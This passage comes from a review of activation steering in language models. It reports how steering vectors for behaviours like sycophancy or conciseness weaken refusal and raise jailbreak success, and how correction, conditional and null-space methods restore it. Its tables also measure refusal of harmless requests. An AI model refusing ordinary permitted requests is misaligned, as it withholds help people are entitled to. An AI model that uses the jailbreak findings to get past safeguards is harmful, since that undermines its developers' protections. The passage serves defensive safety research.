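Li and Kasneci argue that because refusal involves several directions, a particular steering vector may disturb a different one from the standard refusal direction. The directions they learned for different behaviours were related but not the same, with cosine similarities of 0.24 to 0.84. On Qwen-7B, a sycophancy vector raised the average ASR by 10.6 points. Removing the average of the three directions learned on that model from the vector reduced the increase to 4.7 points, while removing a direction learned for that vector brought the ASR 5.5 points below the unsteered level.

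The learned direction also does better because the formula can add refusal as well as remove something harmful. Suppose the second coordinate measures refusal and the steering vector is v = (1, 0), which has no refusal component. With r = (0.6, −0.8), the component rᵀv is 0.6 and the corrected vector is (0.64, 0.48), or (0.8, 0.6) after stretching, which pushes toward refusal. This would explain how the corrected vectors made both Qwen models safer than they were without steering.

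With the right r, the formula and the stretching can turn v into any vector of the same length that is less than 90° away, so the search is much freer than the word "removal" suggests. Li and Kasneci conclude that the safety damage comes from a separable part of the vector. Their results more directly support a weaker claim, which may be enough for a developer: near a harmful steering vector there is often another that has a similar effect on behaviour and does much less damage to safety.

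They also tried removing two, four or eight directions from one vector, and found that removing one gave the best balance of safety and steering effect. The parts removed from a single vector add up to a single vector, so removing one well-chosen direction can always give the same result as removing eight. The differences must therefore come from how well each search went, and they don't show how many directions cause the damage.

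### Choosing better examples for the vector

A developer may be able to avoid the damage by building the vector from different examples. Xiong and colleagues tried this with their compliance vector, which they had built from harmless instructions alone. The new version, STEER-BIND, used 50 harmless instructions paired with compliant replies and 50 harmful requests paired with refusals.

| Llama-3-8B | Original | Compliance vector | STEER-BIND |
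|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests refused | 2% | 0% | 1% |
| ASR, direct requests | 4% | 36% | 5% |
| ASR, strongest attack | 73% | 93% | 76% |

Nearly all the damage disappeared, but most of the benefit may have disappeared too. With 100 harmless test prompts, the fall from 2% to 1% is a difference of one prompt. The harmless examples push the vector toward complying and the harmful ones push it toward refusing, so they may have largely cancelled out, leaving a vector with little effect. Xiong and colleagues call the study preliminary, and it covers one model. Goyal and Daumé also included refusals of harmful requests in their examples, but their steered models still became easier to jailbreak.

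The source of the examples also matters. In *Genesis Steering*, Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues (2026) proposed building a refusal vector from the model's own fine-tuning data, since those data shaped its refusals. They compared vectors built from seven safety datasets. Three of these were in the training data of Tülu-3-8B, an open model, and none was known to be in that of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The scores below show how often at least one strength of the vector could switch an answer between refusing and complying without making the text incoherent, averaged over both directions.

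| Dataset | Used to train Tülu? | Tülu-3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix | Yes | 0.990 | 0.960 |
| WildJailbreak | Yes | 0.956 | 0.907 |
| CoCoNot | Yes | 0.924 | 0.867 |
| CoCoNot, examples left out of training | No | 0.928 | 0.887 |
| HH-RLHF | No | 0.977 | 0.935 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | No | 0.929 | 0.794 |
| Do-Not-Answer | No | 0.730 | 0.667 |

The data Tülu was trained on did better on average on Tülu, but its advantage was even larger on Llama. CoCoNot examples worked equally well on Tülu whether or not Tülu had trained on them. The advantage therefore seems to come from the quality of the datasets, not from the model's having seen them.

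When a model's training data are secret, Bodin and colleagues suggest guessing which examples it was trained on from the probability it assigns to their answers. On Tülu, vectors built from the top-ranked examples were at best slightly better than vectors built from random ones. On Llama, they scored 0.06 to 0.45 lower than the random ones. Building vectors from several datasets and testing each one looks safer. The score measures only control over refusal, so a developer would have to test for side effects separately.

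### Steering only when a request looks harmful

Another option is to leave the vector alone and control when it acts. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, add a refusal vector only if the activation passes a test:

h′ = h + f(h)·αv

Here f(h) is 1 if the similarity between h and a "condition vector" for harmful requests is on the right side of a threshold, and 0 otherwise. This test resembles the linear classifier that Stickland and colleagues used to switch steering on.

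Two methods in this literature share the abbreviation CAST. Lee and colleagues' Conditional Activation Steering changes when a vector is applied, while Li and Kasneci's Constrained Ablation for Safe STeering, the search described above, changes the vector itself.

Conditional steering raised refusal of harmful requests from 19.3% to 83.3% in Hermes 2 Pro, a model with no preference training, while refusal of harmless requests rose only from 1.0% to 2.4%. In a Qwen model, refusal of harmful requests rose from 45.8% to 90.7%, and refusal of harmless requests rose from zero to 2.2%. The harmless requests were ordinary instructions, which are easy to tell apart from harmful ones. Developers can also combine conditions, for example to refuse both hate speech and legal questions, or reverse a condition so that a health assistant refuses everything except health questions.

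A threshold makes every mistake a full-strength one. Null-space steering avoids this by making the push depend smoothly on the activation. In *AlphaSteer*, by Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), a matrix Δ computes the push from the activation itself:

h′ = h + λΔh

The method fits Δ so that the push it adds, Δh, is close to zero for harmless requests and close to the refusal vector for harmful ones. Suppose harmless activations vary only in their first coordinate, as in (3, 0) and (5, 0). If Δ ignores that coordinate, the push on them is zero. A harmful request with activation (4, 2) has a nonzero second coordinate, which Δ can turn into a push toward refusal. If a jailbreak disguises the request and moves its activation to (4, 1), the push is only half as strong.

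Real harmless activations vary at least slightly in almost every direction, so Sheng and colleagues treat the directions with the least variation as if they had none. Steering therefore still changes the activations on harmless requests slightly.

In their tests, the share of jailbreaks that the models resisted rose from 48% to 92% in Llama-3.1-8B, from 21% to 97% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 25% to 98% in Gemma-2-9B. The share of XSTest's harmless questions that the models answered fell by at most 2.8 percentage points. A plain refusal vector stopped every attack on Llama, but the model then answered only 4% of the harmless questions. With conditional steering, all three models scored zero on two maths tests, apparently because maths problems triggered the condition meant for harmful requests.

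Other researchers have applied the idea to models that process images or sound. *Principled Steering via Null-space Projection for Jailbreak Defense in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses a similar constraint. *SARSteer* (2025), for audio models, takes a fixed refusal vector and removes the directions in which activations from harmless inputs vary most. The vector still shifts every input, so this method limits the side effects but does not switch steering off for harmless inputs.

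### Do these methods leave ordinary requests alone?

An independent test found much larger side effects. *PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 harmful prompts that each model had answered. For each prompt, it generated 19 harmful variants and 10 harmless neighbours that reused either the prompt's structure or its alarming words. The table gives the share of harmful prompts refused, then the share of harmless neighbours answered.

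| Model | No steering | Plain refusal vector | Conditional steering | AlphaSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40% / 99% | 96% / 67% | 83% / 82% | 93% / 94% |
| Mistral-7B | 32% / 99% | 90% / 63% | 68% / 91% | 73% / 96% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31% / 97% | 88% / 48% | 82% / 71% | 88% / 74% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 18% / 99% | 87% / 28% | 59% / 77% | 66% / 95% |

Both selective methods left fewer harmless requests unanswered than the plain vector did, but on Llama each still failed to answer more than a quarter of them. Most of AlphaSteer's mistakes on Llama came from prompts that shared the harmful prompt's structure rather than its words.

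General tests can completely miss a model's failure to answer harmless prompts. Conditional steering lowered Llama's MMLU score by only 0.07 points, while the share of harmless neighbours it answered fell by 26 points. AlphaSteer lowered MMLU by 2.5 to 10.3 points, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it barely affects ordinary inputs. Canesse and colleagues note that these methods are sensitive to their settings, which may explain part of the difference between these results and the original ones.

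These studies all used selective steering to add refusal. A developer could also use it to protect refusal from an unrelated vector, such as one for JSON output, by switching that vector off on harmful requests. This would be weakest against jailbreaks. If the model internally represents a disguised request as harmless, as Goyal and Daumé found in Qwen, the vector would stay on when the model's margin is smallest.

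### Penalising changes to the model's predictions

Steering vectors can be optimised with a KL penalty like the one in RLHF. In *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) optimise a separate set of vectors for each prompt and add them just before the model converts its final activation into token probabilities. The optimisation raises a reward, such as a preference score, while the KL penalty discourages departure from the unsteered predictions.

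Entesari and colleagues use a penalty that approximates the KL divergence as half the variance of the changes in token scores, weighted by the tokens' original probabilities. Raising the score of a token with a probability of 0.5 by 1 gives a penalty of 0.125. The same rise for a token with a probability of 0.01 gives about 0.005, and raising every token's score equally gives zero, because the probabilities don't change. The approximation is reliable only for small vectors. The length of the vector would be a simpler penalty, but two vectors of equal length can have very different effects.

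On preference and coding tasks with four models of about 1 to 14 billion parameters, the method achieved the highest average reward in six of seven settings. Its answers were about as varied and coherent as those from generating many answers and keeping the best. These tasks don't test refusal, but the method may help preserve it, because turning a likely refusal into an answer greatly changes the model's predictions and so carries a high penalty. A large enough reward for complying could outweigh that penalty. The method also has to generate and score many answers for every prompt, while a corrected vector takes no more compute to use than an ordinary one.

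### What can't a corrected vector do?

A corrected vector is fitted to one version of one model. Since retraining can rotate the directions behind both refusal and the steered behaviour, a developer would have to retest the vector after any update and probably repeat the search. The search also requires the model's weights, so a customer who can only send prompts can't do it.

Correcting the vector also requires a separate set of harmful prompts, even if the vector is for something as harmless as brevity, and the protection may not cover harms or attacks unlike those in the prompts. Li and Kasneci, for example, left out the multilingual part of one of their sources. Their safety loss measures only the opening words of refusals, so it doesn't protect honesty or fairness, or catch an answer that starts with a refusal and then complies.

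The evidence covers few behaviours. Li and Kasneci chose the three in their main tests because those behaviours respond well to steering, which many don't. They also tested sycophancy, preference for immediate rewards, and conciseness, but only on Qwen-7B. The correction worked for all three, which is encouraging for everyday uses of steering. For example, the original conciseness vector raised the average ASR by 8.0 points, while the corrected one lowered it by 12.3 and shortened answers just as much.

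Correcting each vector separately also doesn't guarantee that several will be safe together. Their shifts add up, so two vectors that each slightly reduce the model's margin for refusing a harmful request could make it comply when a developer applies both.
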